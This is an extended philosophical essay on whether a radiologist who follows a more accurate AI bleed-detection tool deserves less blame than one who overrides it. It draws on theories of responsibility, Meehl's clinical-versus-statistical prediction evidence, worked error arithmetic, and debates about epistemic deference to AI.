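# Whether professionals are justified in feeling less responsible when they follow a reliable algorithm

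## The question and the terms it depends on

Algorithms now advise professionals on individual cases in many fields. A judge deciding on bail may see a score for the defendant's risk of reoffending, a pilot may get an alert with an instruction to climb, and a radiologist may open a scan on which software has already marked something abnormal. Here, a tool is an algorithm that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation on a particular case. The professional still decides, and can follow the tool by acting on its recommendation or override it by acting against it. Professionals who follow a tool often feel less responsible for a bad outcome than those who override one. Whether that feeling is justified is an ethical question, though law and statistics help answer it.

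### One missed bleed, four versions

Suppose a radiologist in an emergency department checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull, which can kill a patient if treatment comes late. A tool also reads each scan and shows either "bleed" or "no bleed". In earlier tests, it outperformed radiologists. She and the tool disagree about one scan. She reports that there is no bleed, and the hospital sends the patient home.

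That leaves open whether it was she or the tool that took the scan to be clear, and whether it really was clear.

| Version | Tool's message | Her own reading | Her report | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed, rightly | No bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Has no bleed |
| Followed, wrongly | No bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Has a bleed and suffers brain damage |
| Overrode, rightly | Bleed | No bleed | No bleed | Has no bleed |
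| Overrode, wrongly | Bleed | No bleed | No bleed | Has a bleed and suffers brain damage |

"Rightly" and "wrongly" refer only to how the scan turned out. The subject is difficult mostly because a sensible decision can turn out wrong and a careless one can turn out right.

The two versions that end badly have the same report, the same bleed and the same injury. In one, the radiologist gave up her own reading and followed the tool, and in the other she overrode the tool and kept her own. The question is whether she deserves less blame for following the tool than for overriding it. A useful baseline is a colleague who has no tool and misses the same bleed through an honest misreading. If following does deserve less blame than overriding, that could be because following lowers blame below the colleague's or because overriding raises it above.

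All four versions assume that the radiologist and the tool disagree. When they agree, she follows the tool only in the sense that her report matches its output, and she would have written the same report without it. She defers to the tool when she follows it because it is more reliable than she is, even where she would have judged differently.

Real tools for this job perform almost as well as the one in the case. Kuo, Häne and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography*, claimed accuracy comparable to that of highly trained radiologists, and their network also found some abnormalities that radiologists had missed. *A comparison of performance between a deep learning model with residents* found that the model had higher sensitivity than doctors in training, meaning it caught a larger share of real bleeds, but lower specificity,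 meaning it correctly identified a smaller share of clear scans. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, which they judged equivalent to experienced clinicians. The tool's superiority is therefore an assumption of the case. It is deliberately generous, because if following a better judge does not lower blame, following an equal or worse one is unlikely to.

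### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about whether the radiologist is responsible may mean different things by the word. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, although he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. His doctors thought him responsible for his actions, and the courts found him legally responsible. Johnson's encyclopaedia article *Responsibility* quotes the story and lists the four senses Hart distinguished: role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

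Causal responsibility is the simplest of these, and the only one that storms and software can have. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list to AI systems and count an actor as causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even if not the main one. They suggest that an actor is a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. When the radiologist wrongly followed the tool, such a set contains the bleed, the tool's message, her report and the discharge, so she and the tool are both causes. When she wrongly overrode the tool, its message is not part of the set, because the message was correct.

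She is a cause of the harm in both versions, though, and on this test she is no less a cause because the tool is one too, so causation is not a fixed quantity that the two divide between them. Some research does try to divide it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the human's share in a decision made with a computer aid as something to calculate and measure, and distinguishes it from felt responsibility, the person's own sense of how far they are answerable for the outcome. Even a sound way of dividing causation would not divide blame in the same proportions. A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary contributes less to it than the burglars do, but he may still have completely neglected his duty.

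Role responsibility consists of the duties a person has because of their position. In all four versions, the radiologist's position requires her to read the scan and sign the report. Porter and colleagues divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and argue that an AI system can have only tasks, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. If they are right, the hospital can give the tool the task of reading scans, but not the duty of care towards the patient. They also hold that a person should be able to fulfil a role with the abilities and support they actually have, and mention the unrealistic expectation that a human can take over a self-driving vehicle in an instant. A job description that required the radiologist to catch every error made by a tool better than herself might fail by the same standard.

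Liability responsibility concerns who must pay, or suffer some other legal sanction. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Johnson's example is a company that must compensate for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Liability can also fall on several people at once. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes German hospitals in which the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient may also sue the attending physician personally. Liability is therefore an uncertain guide to blame, though the two can coincide.

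Capacity responsibility is a person's fitness to be held responsible at all. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) finds two capacities at the core of Hart's argument: the cognitive capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action, and the volitional capacity to control one's own behaviour. An ordinary radiologist has both, whatever she decides.

### Answering for a decision and being to blame for it

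To explain why one radiologist might deserve less blame than the other, we need to add to Hart's four senses a distinction between answerability and blameworthiness. Answerability is having to explain and justify a decision, and blameworthiness is deserving blame for it.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) separates them with an everyday example. You find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour tells you that he drove into it. You would not blame him at once, since it may not have been his fault, but you would expect him to explain, and you could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. If he says that he swerved because a small boy ran into the road, he is offering a justification, which is a claim that he did the right thing in the circumstances. If he says that his steering failed although he maintains his car conscientiously, he is offering an excuse. He admits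 that he had no good reason to hit your car but claims that he was not at fault. Either explanation averts the blame if it is true and good enough. You can still blame him if he swerved to miss a snail or had neglected to have the car checked.

Averting blame in this way is very different from denying responsibility. The neighbour who justifies himself admits that he damaged the car and owes you an account, while the neighbour who says "it was Jones, not I" admits neither. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* also argues that in moral life we must answer even for harms we cause by faultless accident. Being answerable for a harm creates a presumption that we are to blame, which we can defeat by giving a good answer.

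The same order applies to people who work with AI. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that someone who supervises an AI system acting for her must first give an answer, and is open to blame only if that answer is inadequate.

A radiologist followed the tool when it was wrong, and the patient's family asks why she sent him home. She replies that the hospital had tested the tool on scans like his, that it had been right more often than she was, that nothing on the screen suggested a malfunction, and that she knew nothing relevant that the tool had missed. If all of this is true and adds up to a good reason for following the tool, she has a justification and is not to blame. She is still fully answerable. The family was entitled to demand the whole explanation from her, and it would have been absurd for her to explain half the decision and refer them to the software for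 the rest. "The tool did it" would be a version of "it was Jones", and it fails because she signed the report and the tool is not an agent from whom anyone could demand an answer.

She might instead have an excuse. For example, movement might have visibly blurred the scan, so that she should not have relied on the tool, but she failed to notice at the end of a double shift the hospital had imposed on her. Following the tool would then have been the wrong decision on the evidence, though her exhaustion might reduce or remove her blame.

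"I went with the tool" can also fail to give the radiologist's reason for her decision. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes responsibility to be the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, by justifying or excusing what one did, and he criticises Hart for putting too much weight on liability. He contrasts such accounts with explanations that treat a person as a mere object, such as someone blown sideways by the wind. The radiologist's sentence can be of either kind. If she means that the tool is more accurate on these scans than she is, she is giving her reason. If she means that the message came up and she clicked, she is describing something that happened to her, and she hasn't told the family why she thought it right to discharge the patient.

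Philosophers usually name two conditions for deserving blame: adequate control over the act and adequate knowledge of what one was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard account in which control is the power to have done otherwise. Both radiologists had that power, since each could have written the opposite report.

The question of knowledge is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things of which a person may need to be aware: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. The radiologist knows that a wrong all-clear can injure a patient and that she could ask a colleague for a second reading. In both of the bad versions, she does not know that this patient is bleeding. Such ignorance normally excuses a person,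 but on the usual view it does not when it is her own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, a man presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. He is to blame for her broken arm if he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button. A radiologist is in a similar position if she never asked how the tool had performed, or how often she is right when she overrides it.

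Philosophers disagree about how far back such faults must go. Michael Zimmerman and some others hold that the man is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his ignorance resulted from an earlier act for which he was to blame. The same condition applies to that earlier act, so blame must always trace back to knowing wrongdoing. Few careless people ever knowingly did wrong, so this view removes much ordinary blame. Its opponents point to a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and gives her food that harms her. Most people would blame the babysitter even though she had no thought of doing wrong. The opponents' view is more useful for comparing the two radiologists, because on Zimmerman's view almost no honest professional is to blame, whether she followed the algorithm or overrode it.

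Some writers think that tools in general weaken both conditions, control and understanding. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher, argues this in the University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020), using the example of a clinician who gives a patient with sepsis more fluids on a system's advice. The system works from fewer facts than the clinician has and cannot explain its advice, so the clinician has less control over the treatment and understands it less. The point about understanding also applies to the CT case, but the point about control applies poorly, since the radiologist sees the same scan as the tool and can reject its message. Weaker understanding also does not by itself favour the radiologist who followed the tool. Both radiologists had a warning that something was wrong, since the one who followed had her own reading and the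 one who overrode had the tool's message. Which of them should have heeded her warning depends on how reliable each warning was.

### What makes a tool the better judge

Accuracy is the share of cases that a tool gets right. On a yes-or-no question such as "is there a bleed?", a tool and a radiologist who agree are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy over the same scans must come from the scans on which they disagree. If the tool is more accurate, it was right on more than half of those.

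A study from a German university hospital shows the same relation in reverse. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 head scans, of which 314 showed a bleed. The tool was right on 95.9% of the scans and the radiologists on 99.4%. The tool caught 12 bleeds that the radiologists had missed but raised 101 false alarms, so when it flagged a scan they had reported as clear, there was a bleed only about one time in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the radiologists, because their own reports served as the standard of truth unless the tool disagreed, in which case another radiologist reviewed the scan. Still, a radiologist who deferred to this tool whenever it raised an alarm would have done worse than one who trusted her own judgment.

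A single accuracy figure can also mislead when the condition is rare. A program that printed "no bleed" on every one of the 2,960 scans would have been right on 89.4% of them but missed every bleed. About one in four of the prototype's alarms was false, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of its all-clears. The radiologist in the case therefore needs to know how often the message on her screen is right, not just how often the program is right overall.

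Many tools state a probability instead of a yes or no, so their calibration also matters. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example that, in a well-calibrated model, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk go on to have the event. The same article distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to rank patients who will have the event above those who will not. A model may do well on one and badly on the other. *Calibration*, an article on predictive models in medicine, describes models that discriminate well but overestimate every patient's risk.

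The opposite failure, good calibration with no ability to tell patients apart, matters more for deference. Imagine a tool that gives each of the 2,960 patients a risk of 10.6%, the average for the group. It is perfectly calibrated, because 10.6% of the patients given that risk have a bleed. But a man with a large haemorrhage and a man with a headache get the same number. Now compare an overconfident radiologist. Only 65% of the patients she rates as 80% likely to be bleeding have a bleed. Her calibration is worse than the tool's, but patients would still have reason to prefer her. So a tool's better calibration is not by itself a reason for a professional to defer to it.

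The same thing can happen outside an invented example. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under the measures of calibration error already in use, a forecaster can get a lower error by always predicting the average than by reporting the true probabilities. In its worked example, the constant forecast's error shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, while the truthful forecaster's error stays at one third or more. This can happen when nearly every case has its own probability. The measure then compares each forecast with a single outcome, which either happened or did not, so even a correct forecast of 60% looks far off.

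So the tool in the case is a better judge than the radiologist only if it is better at telling bleeding patients from the others on scans like the one in front of her. If it reports a probability and she acts on it, that probability also has to be calibrated.

### The disagreement

There are two opposed views on the versions that end badly. On one view, a radiologist who defers to a tool that is more accurate than she is makes the right decision on the evidence, and so deserves less blame for the harm than one who overrode it. On the other, a professional is fully responsible for every decision she makes in her role, including those a tool recommended.

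The first position holds only if doctors can properly rely on software whose workings they cannot follow. In the thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that they can, because the main ethical objections to such models either fail or can be remedied without explaining each output. That argument is about good medical practice, and it would take a further argument to reach a conclusion about blame.

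As stated, the two positions do not contradict each other. Someone can hold that the radiologist who followed the tool is fully answerable, as the second position requires, and also that she can justify her decision and so deserves little or no blame. To conflict with the first position, the second has to include a claim about blame. Its defenders could argue, for instance, that the tool's superiority does not justify her in setting aside her own reading, or that a professional can be to blame for the harm even when she had a justification.

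The question is how much blame a radiologist deserves when she follows a tool, and people's feelings don't settle it. Researchers can measure how responsible professionals feel afterward, and experiments with mock jurors record whom ordinary people blame. But in the same case, a radiologist might feel very little responsibility because she is callous, or a great deal because she is conscientious. Psychologists can help establish whether the conditions for blame are met, for example by measuring how hard it is for a tired radiologist to go against a message on her screen. Someone still has to judge whether that difficulty excuses her.

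## The argument for deferring to a more accurate tool

The case for following the tool against one's own reading has four premises:

1. The tool is more accurate than the radiologist on scans of this kind.
2. She has good evidence that it is.
3. She knows nothing relevant about this scan or this patient that the tool lacks.
4. She should act on whichever judgement is more likely to be right.

If all four hold, she should follow the tool whenever the two disagree. How much blame she deserves is a further matter.

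In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch defend a version of the argument by comparing the tool to a consultant. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI image should adopt the opinion of an MRI expert, who knows the field better and makes more reliable diagnoses. If a system surpasses the expert in knowledge and reliability, the expert should likewise adopt its output. They call this an epistemic obligation, a duty concerning what to believe, and hold that it applies only when all else is equal. Their argument, much like the CT case, stipulates that the system is superior. They warn that researchers had trouble reproducing published results for the systems that existed when they wrote, and that nothing required developers to report where their systems failed.

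The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the general practitioner is unsure, whereas the radiologist has studied the scan and is sure she sees blood. The tool's greater overall accuracy gives her a reason to act against what she sees only if the tool is also more accurate than she is on the scans where they disagree. It is, because the more accurate of the two must be right on more than half of those scans. But a tool that is right on 95% of disagreements warrants far more deference than one that is right on 51%.

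### Are tools more accurate, and can she know it?

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected evidence that simple tools can outdo professionals. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates his question as whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether or not a prisoner will reoffend after release. Meehl concluded that the rule would never do worse than the clinician.

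The earliest study he found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each man who came before the Illinois Parole Board 0 or 1 on 21 facts, such as his age and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. The total was correct for 86% of the men it classed as unlikely to break parole, while two prison psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they classed that way. For men classed as likely to break parole, the total was correct for 51% and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the total gave a prediction for every man.

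Recht reports two later attempts to pool such comparisons. In the 136 that Grove and colleagues gathered in 2000, the mechanical method was ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician. These methods were therefore sometimes worse than clinicians, but seldom, and in a large share of the comparisons it made little difference which was used.

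Recht's explanation is that the way of keeping score nearly guarantees the result. Sort the cases into groups with identical data. A rule must give every case in a group the same forecast, p. Suppose that a share q of the group turns out positive, and that the penalty for each forecast is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if positive, 0 if not). The average penalty in the group is then

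q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. So the best forecast for each case is the rate in its group. Other ways of scoring can have other best answers, but these too depend only on the rate and the scoring method. As long as the future resembles the past, a clinician who has the same data and departs from that answer will do worse on average, however shrewd the departure looked in the individual case. She can beat a well-made rule only if she has information that it lacks, or if the rates have changed since someone compiled them.

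None of this proves that a particular CT tool is more accurate than a particular radiologist. The Siemens Healthineers prototype did worse than the radiologists at the German hospital. Test conditions can also exaggerate a tool's advantage. Bjerring and Busch cite a system for referring patients with eye disease that had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. The gap narrowed considerably once the clinicians could use the patient histories and notes they would normally have. The first premise therefore requires comparing the tool with the radiologist as she normally works, with access to the notes.

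The second premise matters because a justification depends on the evidence a person has. A radiologist who defers to an excellent tool without knowing anything about its performance has been lucky, and luck wouldn't justify her decision to the patient's family. She may not need to know how the tool works. Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that guidance can be appropriate even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it, and that we can judge the process that produced it only by its outcomes.

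Enthusiasm for these tools exceeds the good evidence about their outcomes. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, think that researchers often inflate claims of AI outperforming doctors. Recht adds that statistical rules become outdated as populations change, and that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, expects few current systems to easily meet the conditions for justified deference, but thinks narrowly focused medical imaging tools can come close when developers have validated them rigorously in clinics and doctors can query odd results. So both premises can be true of a tool for reading head scans, but the doctor needs evidence about the specific tool she is using, because the general record of algorithms since the 1920s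 is not enough.

### One thousand scans

Suppose the evidence is in, and it shows that the tool is right on 95% of scans and the radiologist on 90%. Assume that each is as accurate on scans with a bleed as on scans without one, and that their errors are independent, so that a scan which misleads one of them is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. Over 1,000 scans:

- both are right on 855;
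- only the tool is right on 95;
- only she is right on 45;
- both are wrong on 5.

They disagree on 140 scans, and the tool is right on 95 of those, or 68%. If she always follows the tool, she makes 50 errors, and if she always trusts herself, she makes 100. She cannot tell in advance which 45 disagreements she is right about, and if she overrides the tool on all 140, she gives up 95 correct reports to keep 45.

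She does better still if something helps her pick out the 45. Without such help, the odds that the tool is right on a disputed scan are 95 to 45, or about 2.1 to 1. To reverse those odds, she needs evidence that is more than 2.1 times as likely to appear when the tool is wrong as when it is right. Suppose movement has blurred 27 of the 45 disputed scans that the tool gets wrong (60%) and 19 of the 95 that it gets right (20%). Blur is then three times as likely when the tool is wrong. If she overrides the tool only on the blurred scans, she is right on 27 of those 46, and her total errors fall from 50 to 42.

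A professional can have a real reason to doubt a tool and still do worse by acting on it. Suppose the blur is instead present in 38 of the 95 scans the tool gets right. The blur is still evidence against the tool, because it is 1.5 times as likely when the tool is wrong. But if she overrode the tool on all 65 blurred scans, she would be right on only 27, so she should follow the tool on those as well.

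The threshold of 2.1 depends on these accuracy figures and on the assumption that the errors are independent. That assumption is generous, because a faint bleed is hard for anyone to find. If the two were wrong together on 30 scans instead of 5, they would disagree on only 90, the tool would be right on 70 of those, and she would need evidence 3.5 times as likely if the tool is wrong as if it is right. Scans on which both are wrong are also troubling because the tool's result matches her reading, so nothing on the screen prompts her to look again. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for this and criticise the habit of treating agreement between doctor and system as unproblematic.

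### The broken leg

The third premise, that she knows nothing relevant that the tool lacks, has a standard exception, which Meehl himself supplied. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put his chances of going near zero.

The override threshold explains why. Based on the table alone, the odds are nine to one that he goes. A new fact reverses those odds if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes out, and a newly broken leg easily meets that condition. The broken leg is a good reason to override because the table doesn't account for it and it has a strong, obvious effect on whether he goes.

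A radiologist may know such a fact. Suppose the tool flags a bleed, and she knows from the notes that the patient was injected with contrast dye shortly before the scan. Dye that has leaked into the brain can look much like blood, and the tool receives only the images, so she should give the dye a great deal of weight. But if she simply finds the scan unconvincing, she should not count that as further evidence against the tool. Her reading is what made this one of the 140 disagreements, so the odds of 95 to 45 already take it into account.

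If a clinician is right more often when she feels sure, her confidence is extra evidence, and it might be strong enough to justify overriding the algorithm. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice exceptions that a table misses, but he replied that we can check them too, in a passage Recht quotes. When a clinician says that this case is different or that she is surer this time, someone should count how often she is right. If she is right on fewer than half of her overrides, she would have made fewer errors by never overriding. According to a set of university lecture notes, *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, clinicians who may overrule the algorithm perform worse, even with the broken-leg problem in mind. One line in lecture notes is weak evidence, but it fits the pooled comparisons, in which clinicians rarely did better.

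A broken leg is therefore an exception compatible with the argument. The third premise fails in that case, but the general policy of deferring to the tool still holds. The danger is that almost any disagreement with the tool can seem like a broken leg to the person who disagrees.

### What a miss costs

The advice changes once the example includes how rare bleeds are. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed. Then in 50 of the 140 disagreements only the tool reports a bleed, and in the other 90 only she does.

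Of the 50 that only the tool flags, 9.5 on average are real bleeds, so the tool is right only 19% of the time, even though it is more accurate than she is overall. Of the 90 that only she flags, 4.5 on average are real, so the tool is right 95% of the time. The 68% figure is an average over these two groups.

If she acts on whichever answer is more likely to be right, she should therefore report a bleed only when she and the tool both find one. This rule produces far fewer errors than always following the tool, but it misses more bleeds, which is worse than raising false alarms.

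| When she reports a bleed | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she sees one | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| When the tool flags one | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Only when both find one | 14.5 | 4.5 | 19 |
| When either finds one | 0.5 | 130.5 | 131 |

The rule with the fewest errors misses nearly three times as many bleeds as the tool does. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When only the tool flags a bleed, the odds are 40.5 to 9.5 that there is none, so she should still act on the alarm if a miss is more than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm might mean a second reader and a night in hospital, while a miss can mean brain damage, so on any ordinary view the ratio is well above 4.3.

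The fourth premise is therefore false as stated. She should choose the report with the better expected results, which can mean acting on a judgement that is probably wrong. Here the correction helps the case for following the tool, since it implies that she should respond to an alarm she has good reason to doubt.

In the opposite disagreement, the correction can count against following the tool. When she sees a bleed and the tool does not, the tool is right 95% of the time, but she should still report the bleed if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Always following the tool is the best of the four rules only if a miss is between 4.3 and 19 times as bad. With these figures, in the two versions of the missed bleed that end badly, the radiologist who overrode the tool's alarm sent home a man with a 19% chance of a bleed, and the one who followed its all-clear sent home a man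 with a 5% chance. The second radiologist took the smaller risk, but it could still have been too large. A more accurate tool, or one that catches nearly every bleed but raises more false alarms, would make it smaller.

### Replacing her evidence or weighing it

Philosophers ask more generally what you should do with the verdict of an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than you to get the truth about some subject. According to one view, the verdict replaces your own reasons. Lange traces the main argument for this view to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and to Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief. If the authority reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts outright, because any compromise with your own evidence brings your accuracy closer to your own, worse record. Arnon Keren made the idea precise in 2007, in a passage that Pozzi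 and colleagues quote, by saying that an authority's statement gives you both a reason to believe it and a higher-order reason to disregard your other relevant evidence.

The rival view is that the tool's verdict is one more piece of evidence, often a very strong one, to combine with the rest. Lange defends this view for AI.

In the CT example, the two views can lead the radiologist to quite different beliefs. Suppose again that only the tool flags a bleed. If its verdict replaces her reading, she should consider only how often its alarms are right. Over the 1,000 scans it flags 95 real bleeds and raises 45 false alarms (by coincidence, the same numbers as before), so she should be 68% confident of a bleed. If she also counts her own reading, she should be only 19% confident. Either figure would justify keeping the patient in hospital if a miss is bad enough. But at 68% she would have more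 reason to rush into a dangerous treatment than at 19%, and she would tell the family something different.

The example also shows that the track-record argument goes too far in claiming that every compromise lowers accuracy. Always following the tool produces 50 errors, while combining the two readings with the rarity of bleeds produces 19. The radiologist's reading is less reliable than the tool's, but it adds independent information. To reach 19, however, she has to know both accuracy figures and the rate of bleeds, her errors have to be independent of the tool's, and she has to weigh everything correctly. If she instead went with her own reading in half of the disagreements, chosen by mood, she would make 75 errors and would do better to always follow the tool. I expect most people, on most days, to weigh evidence less accurately than the calculation requires.

 

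Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients along with advice from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator and their own judgement equal weight. This is sensible if the two are equally accurate, but it gives the doctor too much influence if the calculator is much more accurate. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a formal version, the "peer model", which averages the clinician's probabilities with the algorithm's. If the clinician thinks a bleed is 20% likely and the algorithm's estimate is 90%, the result is 55%. The average is easy to calculate, but it takes no account of which of the two has the better record.

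Lange's objections to replacement mostly concern its effects on people who practise it. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account when it has not. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but a tool typically gives no such sign. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has nothing left with which to understand the case. Critics use the harsher term "epistemic enslavement" for the position of someone who can never reasonably go against her tool, though that charge mainly concerns control and blame.

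In place of replacement, Lange proposes that a user should defer by default and withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

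The last of these is the broken-leg case. Otherwise the user defers, so in an ordinary disagreement Lange's radiologist acts just as a follower of Raz and Zagzebski would. The two camps therefore differ less in practice than in theory. The practical difference is in how readily the radiologist may reopen the question and whether she keeps her own reading in mind while she follows the tool. The condition about rival authorities also needs care, because if a radiologist who is right 90% of the time counted as "comparably reliable" to a tool that is right 95% of the time, her own dissent would suspend deference in every disagreement.

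### Whether a tool can be an authority

This dispute assumes that a tool can be an epistemic authority, which some philosophers deny. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They hold that the combination of a system and a person who has successfully made it part of her own thinking can become an expert and an authority instead, and that any duty to defer is owed to that combination. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a notice about the same article, AI systems can still hold a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that the comparison with experts had to show only that AI can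 be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They regard AI as a new kind of case, in which being a scientific instrument does not necessarily rule out being an expert.

The four premises withstand this objection because they concern accuracy and evidence rather than expertise. A nurse should believe a thermometer over her hand even though the thermometer doesn't understand fever. One can also rely on a source without granting it authority in Keren's sense, a distinction that *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* draws for human experts. Ferrario and colleagues do have a point against comparing the tool to a consultant. A consultant can notice that a question is odd, or ask what the patient was doing when the headache began. If the tool cannot, someone else has to, and only a person who knows the tool well can do so.

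Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, are more cautious advocates of deference than Bjerring and Busch. They argue that using such algorithms involves trade-offs in what doctors can know and in what they ought to do. In their example, as Pozzi and colleagues describe it, a dermatologist disagrees with an algorithm about a possible skin cancer when both are about equally confident. Because she doesn't know how the algorithm reaches its result, she has trouble deciding how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens still find deferring reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians. That should help it avoid one doctor's lapses, but it would also have learned the mistakes that experts share.

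### Where accuracy gives no answer

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether the patient has a bleed, and that the tool and the radiologist are both trying to get it right. Pozzi and colleagues describe a different kind of disagreement. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a minor artery of the lung. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, and a clot this small may not need treatment. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

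A hypothetical system called PE-TER, in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give none and watch the patient closely. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about bleeding again.

Part of this disagreement is a broken-leg problem. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about the worries, and PE-TER may have access to neither. But suppose someone entered all of this information, and the doctor and the system agreed on every number. To use invented figures, out of 100 patients like this one, 3 would have a dangerous second clot without treatment and 1 would with it, and treatment would cause 4 major bleeds. Treatment would then prevent two clots and cause four bleeds. It would be better for a patient who considers such a clot more than twice as bad as such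 a bleed, and worse for one who considers it less than twice as bad. Both recommendations are cautious, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, but one guards against clots and the other against bleeds.

No test on past patients could show that PE-TER is right more often than Dr Parker about which treatment to recommend. Researchers can check a diagnosis against a later scan, but they can check a treatment recommendation only against a measure of a good outcome that someone has chosen. Recht makes the same point about prediction in general, arguing that once we choose how to score decisions, the best decision follows mechanically, and the disagreement is then about the choice of score. If PE-TER's developers counted deaths from clots and left out the patient's dread of another haemorrhage, then its excellent record shows how well it pursues the developers' priorities.

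The case is limited as an objection to deference because PE-TER performs only about as well as human clinicians. It therefore fails the first premise, that the tool is more accurate, regardless of values. But the objection would still hold for a better system. If PE-TER predicted clots and bleeds far more accurately than Dr Parker, she would have an excellent reason to adopt its probabilities, but no reason to adopt its recommendation over the patient's own view of which danger is worse.

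*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between rival authorities when they have no means of assessing either, and it leaves the clinician responsible for seeing that decisions serve the patient's interests. The objection is right about probabilities, since the patient is poorly placed to judge whether the risk of a bleed is 4% or 8%. But he is very well placed to say how much he fears one. Dr Parker's job is to keep the question of how likely a bleed is separate from the question of how much he fears it, and she may end up with a treatment neither she nor the system first proposed, such as a short course of blood thinners.

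Medical students seem to favour the doctor in such cases. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 respondents agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested and accurate algorithm on a treatment decision. 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. The survey doesn't show the students' reasons, and it asked about treatment, where the argument for deference is weakest. Their answers therefore don't show that they would back a radiologist who saw no bleed against a more accurate tool that flagged one.

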